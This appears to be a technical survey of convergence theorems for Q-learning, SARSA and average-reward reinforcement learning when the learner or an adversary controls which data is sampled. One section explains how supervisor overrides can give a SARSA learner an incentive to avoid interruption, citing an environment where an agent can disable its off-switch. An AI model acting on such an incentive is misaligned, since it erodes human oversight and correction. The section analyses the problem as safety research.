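# Which convergence guarantees survive when the learner or an adversary controls sampling

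## Value learning, sampling and what a convergence theorem promises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, usually called the learner or the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Many of its methods keep an estimate of how much reward each action will bring and revise it slightly after every step. For the best-known methods, mathematicians have proved convergence theorems, which guarantee that the estimates approach the correct values if the method runs long enough. Each theorem relies on assumptions about where the data comes from, typically that a fixed rule chooses the actions, or at least that every action keeps being tried, and that nobody tampers with the results.

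Those assumptions often fail in practice. A learner may choose actions using estimates it is still revising, a human supervisor may override those choices, or someone with a stake in the outcome may delete or fake records. Only some convergence guarantees survive in these cases, and identifying them requires a few definitions.

### States, actions and values

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. In state s the learner takes action a, receives the reward r(s,a), and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, multiplies a reward by γ for each step of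 delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35, and a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The Q-value of a state and action under a policy is the expected discounted reward from taking that action in that state and following the policy afterwards. Q* is the Q-value when all later actions are optimal. A learner that had the whole Q* table could behave optimally by acting greedily, which means picking the action with the largest entry in each state.

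Q* satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max_b Q*(s′,b), with the sum running over all next states s′.

An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Putting any table Q into the equation's right-hand side gives a table TQ. T is a max-norm contraction (applying it to two tables multiplies the largest difference between their entries by at most γ), so exactly one table satisfies TQ = Q. Applying T repeatedly converges to that table, but it requires the transition probabilities. A learner doesn't know them and sees only one transition at a time.

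### Two update rules that differ in one term

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, replaces the unknown average in the Bellman equation with the single next state that the learner happened to reach. After a transition from s to s′ under action a with reward r, it sets

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a) ]

where α is the step size, a number between 0 and 1. All other entries stay as they were. SARSA (for state, action, reward, state, action) waits to see which action a′ the learner takes next and uses the value of that one:

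Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Suppose Q(s,a) is 2, the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The next state offers two actions, with current estimates 4 and 1. The learner occasionally chooses at random, and this time it takes the action with estimate 1.

| | Q-learning | SARSA |
|---|---|---|
| Next value in the formula | 4 (the maximum) | 1 (the action taken) |
| Target | 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 |
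| New Q(s,a) | 2 + 0.5 × 2.6 = 3.3 | 2 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = 1.95 |

The same experience raises the estimate under one rule and lowers it under the other. The two rules would have given the same estimate if the learner had taken the action with the higher estimated value.

Both results are correct, because the rules estimate different things. SARSA is on-policy, meaning it estimates the value of the behaviour policy, the one that actually chooses the learner's actions, including the random ones. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it estimates the value of acting optimally from the next step on, whatever the learner actually does. In a standard classroom example, a learner walks beside a cliff and takes one step in ten at random. Q-learning finds the shortest path, right along the edge, but keeps falling off during training because of the random steps. SARSA finds a longer path farther from the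 edge and collects more reward during training.

According to *Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), Singh and colleagues proved in 2000 that SARSA's table converges to the optimal values, Q*, if the policy never stops exploring but becomes greedy in the limit. The theorem therefore allows the learner's own estimates to influence which data it collects, provided the policy meets both conditions.

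### Small noisy steps

Both rules are instances of stochastic approximation, a method that Robbins and Monro published in 1951 for solving an equation when only noisy measurements are available. Chen and Maguluri (2026), in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*, write the general scheme as

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + αₖ [ F(xₖ, Yₖ) − xₖ ]

For Q-learning, x is the whole Q-table, Y is the transition just observed, and F gives the noisy correction based on that one transition. The classical step-size conditions require Σαₖ to be infinite and Σαₖ² to be finite.

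Because the step sizes sum to infinity, the estimates can move as far as they need to. Consider a problem without noise, where a step of size α multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. If the steps are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite and the product 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … tends to 1/2, so half of the initial error is never removed.

The requirement that the squared step sizes have a finite sum limits noise. A step of size α adds noise with variance proportional to α², so a finite sum means that the variance of the remaining noise goes to zero. A constant step size violates this condition. In Chen and Maguluri's bound for constant steps, the initial error shrinks geometrically, leaving an error floor proportional to the step size. Practitioners often accept that floor because a learner with constant steps can also track a changing environment.

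Steps of 1/k satisfy both conditions, and in the simplest case they turn the scheme into a running average, as Qian, Xie and colleagues (2024) point out in *Almost Sure Convergence Rates and Concentration of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*. Neither condition does much to determine how fast the scheme converges. In a toy problem with three states and two actions, Qian and colleagues ran Q-learning for a million updates and measured median errors from about 0.0007 to 0.003, depending on how quickly the steps shrank.

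The convergence guarantee depends on sampling because Q-learning updates an entry only when the learner visits it. The step sizes must therefore sum to infinity over the visits to that entry.

*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) uses the proof assistant Lean to verify that Q-learning converges for a fixed behaviour policy. It describes this part of the argument as true under moderate assumptions but hard to formalise. Suppose the step size at time t is 1/t and the learner visits some entry only at times 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The learner visits the entry infinitely often, but the step sizes at those visits add up to only 1, and about 29 percent of the entry's initial error never goes away. Giving each entry its own visit counter and shrinking its step size by that count fixes the problem, though few practitioners do so. Coverage, which this entry lacks, requires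 the learner to keep visiting every state-action pair whose value matters, and often enough for the step sizes in use.

Without noise, and with very small steps, the scheme becomes the differential equation dx/dt = F̄(x) − x, where F̄ is the average of F over the long-run distribution of the data and the right-hand side is the mean update. *The ODE Method for Asymptotic Statistics in Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents the noisy recursion as Euler's method with measurement error added. Euler's method approximates the solution of a differential equation by taking short straight steps. The time elapsed in the equation is the sum of the step sizes, so if that sum were finite, the recursion would stop before the solution reached its equilibrium.

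A theorem of Borkar and Meyn makes the link precise, and *A Unified Switching System Perspective and O.D.E. Analysis of Q-Learning Algorithms* (2019) sets out its conditions. Every solution of the differential equation must converge to the same equilibrium, and every solution of a rescaled version, which describes the flow very far from the origin, must converge to the origin. If the step sizes also meet the two sum conditions and the noise averages to zero, the estimates stay bounded and converge to the equilibrium with probability 1.

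For Q-learning under a fixed behaviour policy that visits the pair (s,a) a fraction d(s,a) of the time, the mean update gives

dQ(s,a)/dt = d(s,a) [ (TQ)(s,a) − Q(s,a) ]

The visiting frequencies d affect how fast each table entry converges but not the value it converges to, as long as none of them is zero. This independence is specific to tables, and methods that represent values by shared features lose it. If the behaviour policy depends on the current estimates, d changes as Q changes, so there is no longer one fixed distribution to average over. The noise in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025) is therefore a Markov chain whose transition rule changes with time, a case with relatively few finite-time results.

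### Five things "it converges" can mean

Someone who calls a learning method convergent may mean any of five guarantees: the estimates stay bounded; they settle on some value; they settle on the correct value; the resulting behaviour is good; or the total loss during learning is close to that of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

Boundedness is the easiest guarantee to obtain. Each Q-learning update is a weighted average of the old entry and a target if no step size exceeds 1. If also no reward exceeds R in absolute value, Qian and colleagues derive that the largest absolute value in the table never exceeds the larger of its starting value and R/(1 − γ). With rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.9 and a table that starts at zero, the bound is 10. The argument holds whichever entry the learner updates and whether or not the sample is genuine, so an adversary who keeps fake rewards in range can't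 push the estimates past 10 either. For the same reason, the bound is almost no evidence that the learner has learned anything.

Other methods have no such bound but may still converge. Qian and colleagues give an example with one state and two equally likely actions. The learner evaluates a policy that always takes the first action, and corrects for the mismatch by doubling the weight of that action's samples. A long enough run of first actions pushes the estimate past any given number, and such a run always has positive probability, yet the estimate converges with probability 1. The step-size conditions alone don't guarantee boundedness. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constructs a process that is unbounded with probability 1 even though its step sizes, (n+1)^(−3/4), meet both conditions.

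Estimates can also remain bounded without converging, as they do under a constant step size in a noisy environment. They can also converge to the wrong value. The simplest example is an entry that is never sampled, which keeps its starting value and therefore converges even if that value is wrong.

A convergence theorem has to state which values the algorithm should converge to. For Q-learning, these are the optimal action values, Q*. For SARSA with a policy that keeps exploring at a fixed rate, they generally can't be Q*, because the next value in the update reflects the reward lost to exploration.

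Accurate values guarantee good behaviour, but the guarantee weakens as γ approaches 1. If a learner acts greedily on its table, its loss compared with optimal behaviour is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest error in the table. That factor is 20 at γ = 0.9 and 200 at γ = 0.99. Qian and colleagues use this standard bound to turn value errors into policy losses. Behaviour can also be perfect when the values are badly off, since only the ranking of the actions matters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a simulation of treatment rules in which both statistical models behind an estimator were wrong and the learned rule still did well. The errors shifted the estimated difference between treatments without changing its sign.

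Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. It includes losses during learning, which the other guarantees ignore. A learner that acts at random forever can learn Q* exactly while still collecting low rewards. A learner that makes mistakes at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on will have made only 20 after a million rounds, so its average loss is negligible, but it will never stop making them. Qian and colleagues cite a 2017 result of Dann and colleagues to the same effect, that small regret need not make the policy's performance converge. Whether such rare mistakes are acceptable depends on whether their damage can be undone.

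### Four powers over the data

"Controlling the sampling" is similarly vague. It can mean choosing which entry the learner updates, choosing the action it executes, dropping samples after seeing them, or falsifying the rewards or next states.

Chen and colleagues organise their subject by how data reaches the learner, with three cases that differ in how much the learner can choose. With a simulator, the learner can request a sample of any state and action. Online, it chooses only its next action and must continue from whatever state follows. Offline, it cannot choose any samples and gets a fixed set of records from one or more earlier policies, which may be unknown.

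Picking entries or actions leaves one fact intact. Given the state and action, the reward and next state still come from the true environment. So the Q-learning target is right on average, namely (TQ)(s,a), however cunningly somebody picked the pair, provided they picked it before seeing the outcome. What they can do is starve an entry of visits. (SARSA is more exposed, because the next action appears in its target, and whoever chooses that action changes what the learner is estimating.)

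Dropping samples after seeing their rewards can bias a value estimate, and collecting more samples doesn't remove the bias. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and a censor deletes half of the 1s. The remaining records are all genuine, but they average one third, while the true mean is one half.

A tamperer can go further and falsify the data. At γ = 0.9, adding 0.1 to the reward of a single action that leads back to the same state raises the apparent value of repeating that action forever by 1. The convergence theorem may still apply in full to the falsified data, but the table then converges to the Q* of an environment that doesn't exist. Better coverage doesn't fix either kind of tampering, though limits on how much the tamperer may delete or alter sometimes can.

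### Where safety comes in

Some desired safety properties are implicitly convergence claims. One is that a supervisor's override should not affect the learner's final preferences. If a supervisor, rather than chance, forces the action with estimate 1 in the table of updates above, Q-learning's target is still 4.6, while SARSA's is 1.9. Under SARSA, the interruption therefore makes the preceding state look worse, and a learner acting on these values has a reason to avoid being interrupted.

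*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes one where the agent can step on a button that disables its off-switch. It classes Q-learning as safely interruptible because what Q-learning learns doesn't depend on the behaviour policy, and SARSA as not safely interruptible without a modification. Orseau and Armstrong introduced the formal property. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates it as a requirement that the learner end up with a policy that would be optimal if no interruption ever occurred again. Q-learning has this property only under conditions on exploration. In particular, the supervisor can't interrupt all the time, and the probability of an interruption taking effect may approach 1 only in the limit. An override that always blocks an action determines the data, because the learner then gets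 no samples for that action's entry.

A learned estimate of harm has the same problem. If we replace the reward with a measure of harm, the same update rules estimate expected future harm. But the actions whose harm matters most are the ones that a cautious learner avoids and a competent supervisor blocks. If the table starts at zero harm, the estimate for an action that nobody tries stays at zero. And if the worst incidents are missing from the logs, for example because a crash also stops the recording, the estimate settles at a value that is too low, however long training lasts.

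People also want behaviour in deployment to match behaviour in training, but a limit that is correct for the training environment may be wrong for the one where the system is deployed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists as an open problem that a policy's value in historical data need not equal its value after deployment. It labels this entry as practitioners' synthesis, not a result from the literature. As partial remedies, it suggests reweighting the data for measured shifts in the population and monitoring whether the data still covers the cases that arise. Unmeasured changes in the environment and feedback from the deployed system into its own data remain open problems.

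## Updating entries in any order

The mildest way to control a learner's data is to choose which entry of its table it updates next. Under a few conditions, tabular Q-learning with a discount factor below 1 converges to Q* with probability 1 under any order of updates, even if an adversary chooses the order and can read the whole table and every past sample. This result comes from *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (Tsitsiklis, 1994) and *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, 1993).

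Watkins and Dayan published a convergence proof for Q-learning in 1992. According to Tsitsiklis, it implicitly assumes that step sizes don't depend on what happens during learning, so it doesn't cover a learner that chooses its updates based on experience, or even one that follows a trajectory. The differential equation for the mean update can't prove convergence for every order either, because it averages over long-run visiting frequencies, which may not exist when an adversary chooses the order.

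### Shrinking boxes

Suppose for now that there is no noise and every update replaces the old entry completely. Suppose also that γ = 0.9 and every entry of the table is within 10 of its correct value, so the table lies in a box of half-width 10 centred on Q*. Because the Bellman map T is a max-norm contraction, the target for any entry is within 9 of its correct value, wherever the table lies in the box. An updated entry therefore stays within 9 of its correct value, since the targets of later updates are also within 9. Once every entry has been updated at least once, the whole table is in a box of half-width 9. Repeating the argument gives half-widths of 8.1, 7.29 and so on, and after 44 such rounds the largest error is below 0.1.

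A round ends once every entry has been updated at least once. The order of updates doesn't matter, and neither do extra updates to some entries, even a thousand of them.

Because a box is a product of separate intervals, one entry can move into its smaller interval before the others do. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis generalized this in a theorem, which *Universal Reinforcement Learning in Coalgebras* (2025) restates. Suppose the map sends each set in a nested sequence into the next, and each set is a product with one factor per component. Then updating the components in any order leads to the fixed point.

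Actual Q-learning takes small, noisy steps, so Tsitsiklis splits an entry's error into two parts and bounds them separately. The first part is the error without noise. From the edge of a box of half-width D, it drifts towards γD, because each update averages the old value with a target in the smaller box of half-width γD. The second part is the accumulated noise. Each update multiplies it by 1 − α and adds α times the new noise, and it tends to zero. Once the accumulated noise stays below εγD for good, where ε is a small number, and the drift is then nearly complete, the entry stays within a box of half-width γ(1 + 2ε)D. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, each box is 0.99 times as wide as the one before, so the widths shrink much more slowly than they would with a factor of 0.9, but they still go to zero.

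Jaakkola and colleagues reach the same conclusion using Dvoretzky's older theorem on stochastic approximation. They track the error, which is the difference between the current table and Q*. They require that the expected correction shrink the error's max norm by a fixed factor and that the variance grow no faster than the square of the error. Their theorem also covers TD(λ), a family of methods for predicting the value of a fixed policy.

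### What each premise does

Under the contraction premise, every entry's target has a smaller error than the largest current error. A weighted max norm, which divides each entry's error by a positive weight before taking the largest, also works. Tsitsiklis uses one for undiscounted tasks in which every policy eventually reaches a final state where all further rewards are zero.

Updates to every entry must continue forever. A single early update isn't enough, even without noise, because its target was computed from other entries that were still wrong. If the learner stops updating an entry, that entry's interval stops shrinking, so the box can't get any narrower in that direction.

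The two step-size conditions must hold for each entry separately. If the learner uses a count-based step of 1/N at an entry's Nth update, that entry's steps sum to infinity and their squares sum to π²/6, however many updates to other entries come in between. The adversary could then violate the conditions only by permanently stopping an entry's updates.

The last premise is that the learner or adversary chooses the entry and step size before seeing the outcome, so that the noise averages to zero given everything known at the time of the choice. An adversary that drops samples after seeing their rewards violates this premise, but a learner can also violate it on its own. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability and then ends the episode. If the learner doubles its step size whenever the reward is 1, its estimate settles around 2/3 instead of 1/2.

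Most of Tsitsiklis's other conditions are weak. Rewards may be unbounded as long as their variance is finite. Parallel processors may compute updates from outdated copies of the table, provided each processor eventually discards any given old value.

### Why the theorem gives no deadline

Suppose one entry starts with an error of 10. An adversary can leave it alone for the first billion updates, update it once, and then leave it alone for a trillion more. The theorem still applies as long as every entry gets infinitely many updates. But for any deadline, some permitted order keeps the error at 10 until after the deadline. The theorem therefore does not guarantee how accurate the table will be at any particular time.

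*V-SHARE* (2026) derives that the average update shrinks the max-norm error by a contraction factor of 1 − μ(1 − γ) per unit of step size, where μ is the fraction of updates that go to the least-updated entry. At γ = 0.9 and μ = 0.01, the factor is 0.999. An adversary who can push μ towards zero can slow convergence further by bringing the factor closer to 1.

In *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning*, Peng (2026) proves rates for a fixed behaviour policy. The paper also proves a lower bound that comes from entries the trajectory hasn't reached yet. This bound holds for every step-size rule that doesn't look ahead, so cleverer rules of this kind can't beat it.

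The order of updates affects the speed of convergence even when every entry keeps getting updated. Suppose a corridor has ten states with one action each, and the only reward comes on leaving the last state. With a step size of 1 and no noise, sweeping from the last state to the first carries the reward to the start of the corridor in 10 updates. Sweeping from the first state to the last takes 91 updates, because each sweep carries the reward back only one state.

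### A contraction in the wrong norm

It would be natural to guess that any contraction tolerates any order. It doesn't. Consider two numbers with the update rules

x₁ ← 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂

x₂ ← −0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂

The correct answer is (0, 0). Applying both rules at once rotates the point by 45 degrees and multiplies its distance from the origin by 0.849, so joint updates converge quickly. But the map isn't a contraction in the max norm, because it sends (1, 1) to (1.2, 0).

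If the learner updates x₁ some number of times, then x₂ the same number of times, and repeats, the long-run effect of a full round depends on that number.

| Updates per block | Size of the error after a full round, relative to before |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 1.43 |
| very many | 2.25 |

Updates still converge in blocks of three but diverge in blocks of four, even though both numbers get equally many updates. In a very long block, x₁ settles at 1.5x₂, the value at which its own rule leaves it unchanged. Then x₂ settles at −1.5x₁, which is −2.25 times its value at the start of the round. Ten such rounds multiply the error by more than 3,000.

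The Euclidean argument fails because its shrinking sets are discs, which only shrink if both coordinates are updated together. For example, updating x₁ alone from (1, 1) leads to (1.2, 1), which is farther from the origin.

Smaller steps fix this for blocks of constant length. As the steps shrink, it takes many blocks to move the numbers appreciably, so the blocks' effects average out. But the adversary can lengthen the blocks. With steps of 1/N, where N is the number's own update count, the error grows by about a quarter per round, forever, if each block multiplies that count by 100. The updates would have converged if they had been split between the two numbers in any constant proportion and finely mixed. The divergence therefore comes from the long alternating blocks, and an analysis that assumes fixed visiting frequencies would miss it.

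A max-norm contraction guarantees convergence in any update order, but it isn't strictly necessary. Tsitsiklis's second theorem covers monotone maps, in which raising an input never lowers an output. It also requires that the map be continuous with one fixed point, that raising all inputs by the same amount raise no output by more than that amount, and that the estimates stay bounded. The proof again uses boxes, but they needn't shrink by a fixed factor. The theorem applies to finding the shortest route through a network whose links have random non-negative lengths, provided that every cycle has a positive expected length. In this problem some policies circle forever, and the map may not be a contraction. The rotation map is not monotone, because raising x₁ lowers the new x₂.

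### Average reward, where order matters again

A system that schedules a queue runs indefinitely, and its operators usually care about the long-run average delay. For such tasks the learner drops the discount factor and tries to maximise the average reward per step, whose best possible value is r*. The value equation becomes

(HQ)(s,a) − Q(s,a) = r*, where (HQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) max_b Q(s′,b)

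Adding the same constant to every entry of a solution gives another solution with the same greedy actions. It also adds that constant to every entry of HQ, so H isn't a contraction in any norm. At best, H contracts the span, which is half the gap between the largest and smallest entries. It does so, for example, when any two state-action pairs share at least one possible next state.

Chen and Nanda (2025), in *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence*, studied the most obvious algorithm, Q-learning with γ set to 1, under a fixed behaviour policy and the span assumption. With one step-size schedule for all entries, they proved, it converges to the wrong target unless the policy visits all state-action pairs equally often. (Their proposition doesn't exclude r* = 0, but in that case the correct values do solve the equation, so the failure needs a non-zero average.)

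The worse action can end up with the higher estimate even with one state and two actions. Suppose action a pays 1, action b pays 0.9, and both lead back to the same state, so a is better by 0.1. If the behaviour policy takes a 40 percent of the time, the gap between the estimates settles with b ahead by 0.35. Each update of b then raises its estimate by 0.9 times the step size, and each update of a raises its estimate by 1.35 times the step size. Since 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.4 × 1.35, both estimates rise at the same average speed and the gap never closes. A learner acting greedily on these estimates would always choose b.

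Discounted Q-learning avoids this problem because its correction, TQ − Q, is zero at the solution, so weighting it by visiting frequency has no effect there. Here the correction at the solution is r* for every entry, so unequal visiting frequencies change the entries by unequal amounts.

Chen and Nanda fix this problem with count-based steps of size α/(N(s,a) + h), where α and h are constants. An entry that the learner visits half as often then takes steps about twice as large, which cancels the imbalance. They interpret this as importance sampling (reweighting data to mimic a different sampling distribution) with weights estimated from the learner's own counts. If α is large enough, the mean squared error in the span falls roughly as 1/k after k updates. The learner needs count-based steps to reach the correct answer here, whereas in the discounted case they were only a convenience.

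However, they don't restore the guarantee of convergence when an adversary chooses the order of updates. In the two-action example, an adversary can choose a until its count has grown a hundredfold, then b until its count has done the same, and keep alternating this way. With steps of 1/N, a is ahead by about 3.3 at the end of each of its blocks, and b is ahead by about 2.8 at the end of each of its own. The greedy choice therefore keeps switching, even though each action gets infinitely many updates and its steps satisfy both sum conditions.

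### Partial asynchrony

Borkar's theory of asynchronous stochastic approximation rules out such orders with two conditions, together known as partial asynchrony. First, each entry must receive at least a fixed positive share of the updates in the long run. Second, over any stretch of learning with a given total step size, the ratio between the steps that two entries accumulate must approach a limit. Yu, Wan and Sutton (2023) point out in *A Note on Stability in Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation without Communication Delays* that this limit can only be 1 under the accompanying step-size conditions. The asynchronous method then behaves, on average, like one that updates all entries together. The hundredfold blocks satisfy the first condition, since the neglected action's share never falls much below 1 percent of all updates, but they violate the second because one action gets all the steps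 within a block.

Perkins and Leslie (2011), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation with Differential Inclusions*, object that conditions like these are hard to verify before running the algorithm. They instead assume that a Markov chain picks the entries. Its transition probabilities may vary smoothly with the current estimates, but it must be able to reach every entry whatever those estimates are. Each entry then moves at a relative speed between some ε > 0 and 1, and their convergence result requires the limit to attract the estimates under every combination of such speeds. A max-norm contraction meets this requirement, but the rotation map fails it if ε is small.

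*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this construction to a learner that keeps separate estimates for safety. If every entry keeps receiving a steady share of the updates, the limiting safety and optimality results still hold under asynchronous updating, and only the speed of convergence changes. This condition is hard to meet for safety estimates because a cautious learner tends to try dangerous actions less and less often.

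Partial asynchrony matters most for relative value iteration (RVI) Q-learning, which Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar introduced in 2001. It subtracts an estimate of the average reward, for example the current value of one reference entry, from every target. This makes the correction at the solution zero again, so unequal frequencies no longer shift the solution. But raising the reference entry now lowers the targets of other entries, much as the −0.6 did in the rotation example, so the monotone argument no longer applies. Yu, Wan and Sutton (2024), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the maps behind these algorithms are generally neither contractions nor non-expansive (a non-expansive map never increases the distance between two points). The any-order theorems for discounted Q-learning therefore don't apply to them.

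For two decades it was uncertain whether RVI Q-learning's estimates stay bounded. The 2001 paper relied on a claim about asynchronous algorithms that Borkar and Meyn had stated without an explicit proof, and later papers by Wan, Naik and Sutton argued the point incorrectly. Yu, Wan and Sutton then supplied a proof under partial asynchrony. Their proof also allows more general noise, including a bias that fades over time, which arises when actions take varying amounts of time and the learner has to estimate how long.

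The guarantee about where the estimates converge is also weaker than in the discounted case. Yu, Wan and Sutton (2025), in *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration*, treat weakly communicating problems, in which the learner can get from any state to any other, apart from some states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. The value equation can then have solutions that differ by more than a constant. They prove that the estimates approach a connected set of solutions, though the estimates could in principle keep drifting within that set, ever more slowly. Steps of 1/(An) guarantee a single limit, which may still differ from run to run, if the constant A is large enough and each entry's share of the updates settles down fast enough. Steps of 1/(An ln n), again with A large enough, guarantee this without the condition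 on shares.

Finite-time bounds exist only under stricter control of the data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving ε⁻² Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle*, drop the span assumption and require only that some state be reachable from every state under every policy. They analyse a modified problem in which the system stays put with probability one half at each step, and show that H then contracts a specially constructed error measure. With a fixed behaviour policy and count-based steps, the number of samples needed for accuracy ε grows as 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible dependence on ε. But the bound for one version of the algorithm also contains the factor 2^(8K), where K is the longest expected time to reach the reachable state, and this factor is about 10²⁴ when K = 10.

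## Data from a single trajectory under a fixed policy

When an adversary chooses the order of updates, no theorem can bound how long learning will take. A fixed behaviour policy makes such bounds possible because it visits every state-action pair at a steady long-run rate. But each transition in a trajectory starts where the previous one ended, so successive samples are dependent. In the best bounds for discounted tabular Q-learning, this dependence mostly adds a one-time delay at the start of the run. The discount factor and the frequency of the rarest state-action pair usually have a much larger effect on learning time.

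### Mixing time

Suppose a server is either idle or busy. At each step, an idle server becomes busy with probability 0.02, and a busy one becomes idle with probability 0.08. This Markov chain is irreducible, which means it can get from any state to any other. Its stationary distribution, the long-run share of time it spends in each state, is 80 percent idle and 20 percent busy. The moves in the two directions balance at those shares, since 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.2 × 0.08.

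If the server is busy now, the probability that it is busy t steps later is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9ᵗ. The second term is the total variation distance from the stationary distribution, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) defines the mixing time as the number of steps after which this distance is at most 1/4 from every starting point. For the server it is 12 steps. A server that switched state at every step would have no mixing time, because its starting state would determine every later state. Theorems therefore usually require the chain to be aperiodic, which rules out such cycles.

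Dependence makes averages less accurate. If we estimate the busy share from n successive observations, the variance of the estimate is about 3.04/n, compared with 0.16/n for independent observations. We therefore need about 19 times as many successive observations as independent ones to get the same accuracy.

### Two ways to handle dependent noise

Proofs for independent samples rely on noise that averages to zero given everything that happened before. The noise here doesn't, because right after a busy step the server is busy with probability 0.92, not 0.2. This is as true a million steps into the trajectory as at the start. Qian and colleagues point out that mixing helps only over a growing time lag.

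One solution is to condition on what was known many steps earlier. With a step size of 0.001, we can look back 64 steps. Given the estimates from that time, the current sample is almost a fresh draw from the stationary distribution, because the distance from that distribution has fallen below 0.001. The estimates have since moved by at most 0.064 times the largest correction, so they are still close to the earlier ones. With a step size of 0.0001, the lag only has to grow to 86 steps, and the maximum movement falls to 0.0086 times the largest correction. The remaining bias goes to zero as the step size does.

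The other solution uses the Poisson equation. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) traces this technique back to Métivier and Priouret in 1984. Let f be 1 when the server is busy and 0 when it is idle, so that its long-run average f̄ is 0.2. The equation for an unknown function V is

V(y) − Σ P(i|y) V(i) = f(y) − f̄, with the sum running over all next states i.

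*Constant-Stepsize Stochastic Approximation* (2026) gives a solution that adds up all expected future deviations from the average. Starting from busy, these are 0.8 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 8. Starting from idle, they are −0.2 × 10 = −2. We can now split the noise at step n into two parts:

f(Yₙ) − f̄ = [ V(Yₙ₊₁) − E(V(Yₙ₊₁) | Yₙ) ] + [ V(Yₙ) − V(Yₙ₊₁) ]

The first bracket is a prediction error with mean zero given the past, so the standard tools apply to it. The second bracket nearly cancels over time, because its sum over any number of steps is the first value of V minus the last, which is at most 10 in absolute value. If the learner weights the terms by step sizes that decrease to zero, the weighted sum from step m onwards is at most 10αₘ in absolute value, so it goes to zero as m grows.

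In Q-learning, f also depends on the current estimates, so V changes with them and the cancellation is less exact. *Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2026) bounds the remainder by using the fact that the estimates change slowly.

The original Borkar–Meyn theorem, which gives conditions under which a learner's estimates stay bounded, required independent noise. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) extends it to noise from a Markov chain. Tabular Q-learning doesn't need this result because bounded rewards already keep its estimates bounded.

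### How many samples Q-learning needs

Li and colleagues' 2020 bound depends on the mixing time t_mix, the frequency μ of the rarest state-action pair, the desired accuracy ε and the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the learner has to look. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2021) reduced the power of the horizon from 5 to 4. The table compares these bounds with an earlier one by Qu and Wierman, for γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, μ = 0.01 and t_mix = 50. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so its numbers are useful for comparing the bounds but not for planning an experiment.

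| Bound | Order of samples | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Qu and Wierman, 2020 | t_mix / (μ²(1−γ)⁵ε²) | 5 × 10¹² |
| Li and colleagues, 2020 | 1/(μ(1−γ)⁵ε²) + t_mix/(μ(1−γ)) | 10⁹ + 50,000 |
| Li and colleagues, 2021 | 1/(μ(1−γ)⁴ε²) + t_mix/(μ(1−γ)) | 10⁸ + 50,000 |

In the older bound, the mixing time multiplies the total number of samples required, while in the newer ones it appears only in a separate term that doesn't grow as the accuracy target gets stricter. Under the 2021 bound, the mixing time would have to reach about 100,000 steps before this term was as large as the other.

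*Steady-State Convergence of Stochastic Approximation* (Zhang and Xie, 2026) proves that once the table equals Q*, the noise in one update is uncorrelated with the noise in another, which helps explain why dependence does so little harm. The noise is the difference between the sampled target and Q*(s,a), and its mean is zero given the current state and action, whatever happened earlier. The factor of 19 from the server example therefore doesn't apply to this noise. Dependence still matters while the table is wrong, because the average correction then differs from entry to entry and the trajectory may linger among a few entries.

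Poor coverage increases the sample bound much more. If the behaviour policy visits the rarest pair once in 10,000 steps instead of once in 100, both terms grow a hundredfold. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the main term of the 2021 bound by 10,000.

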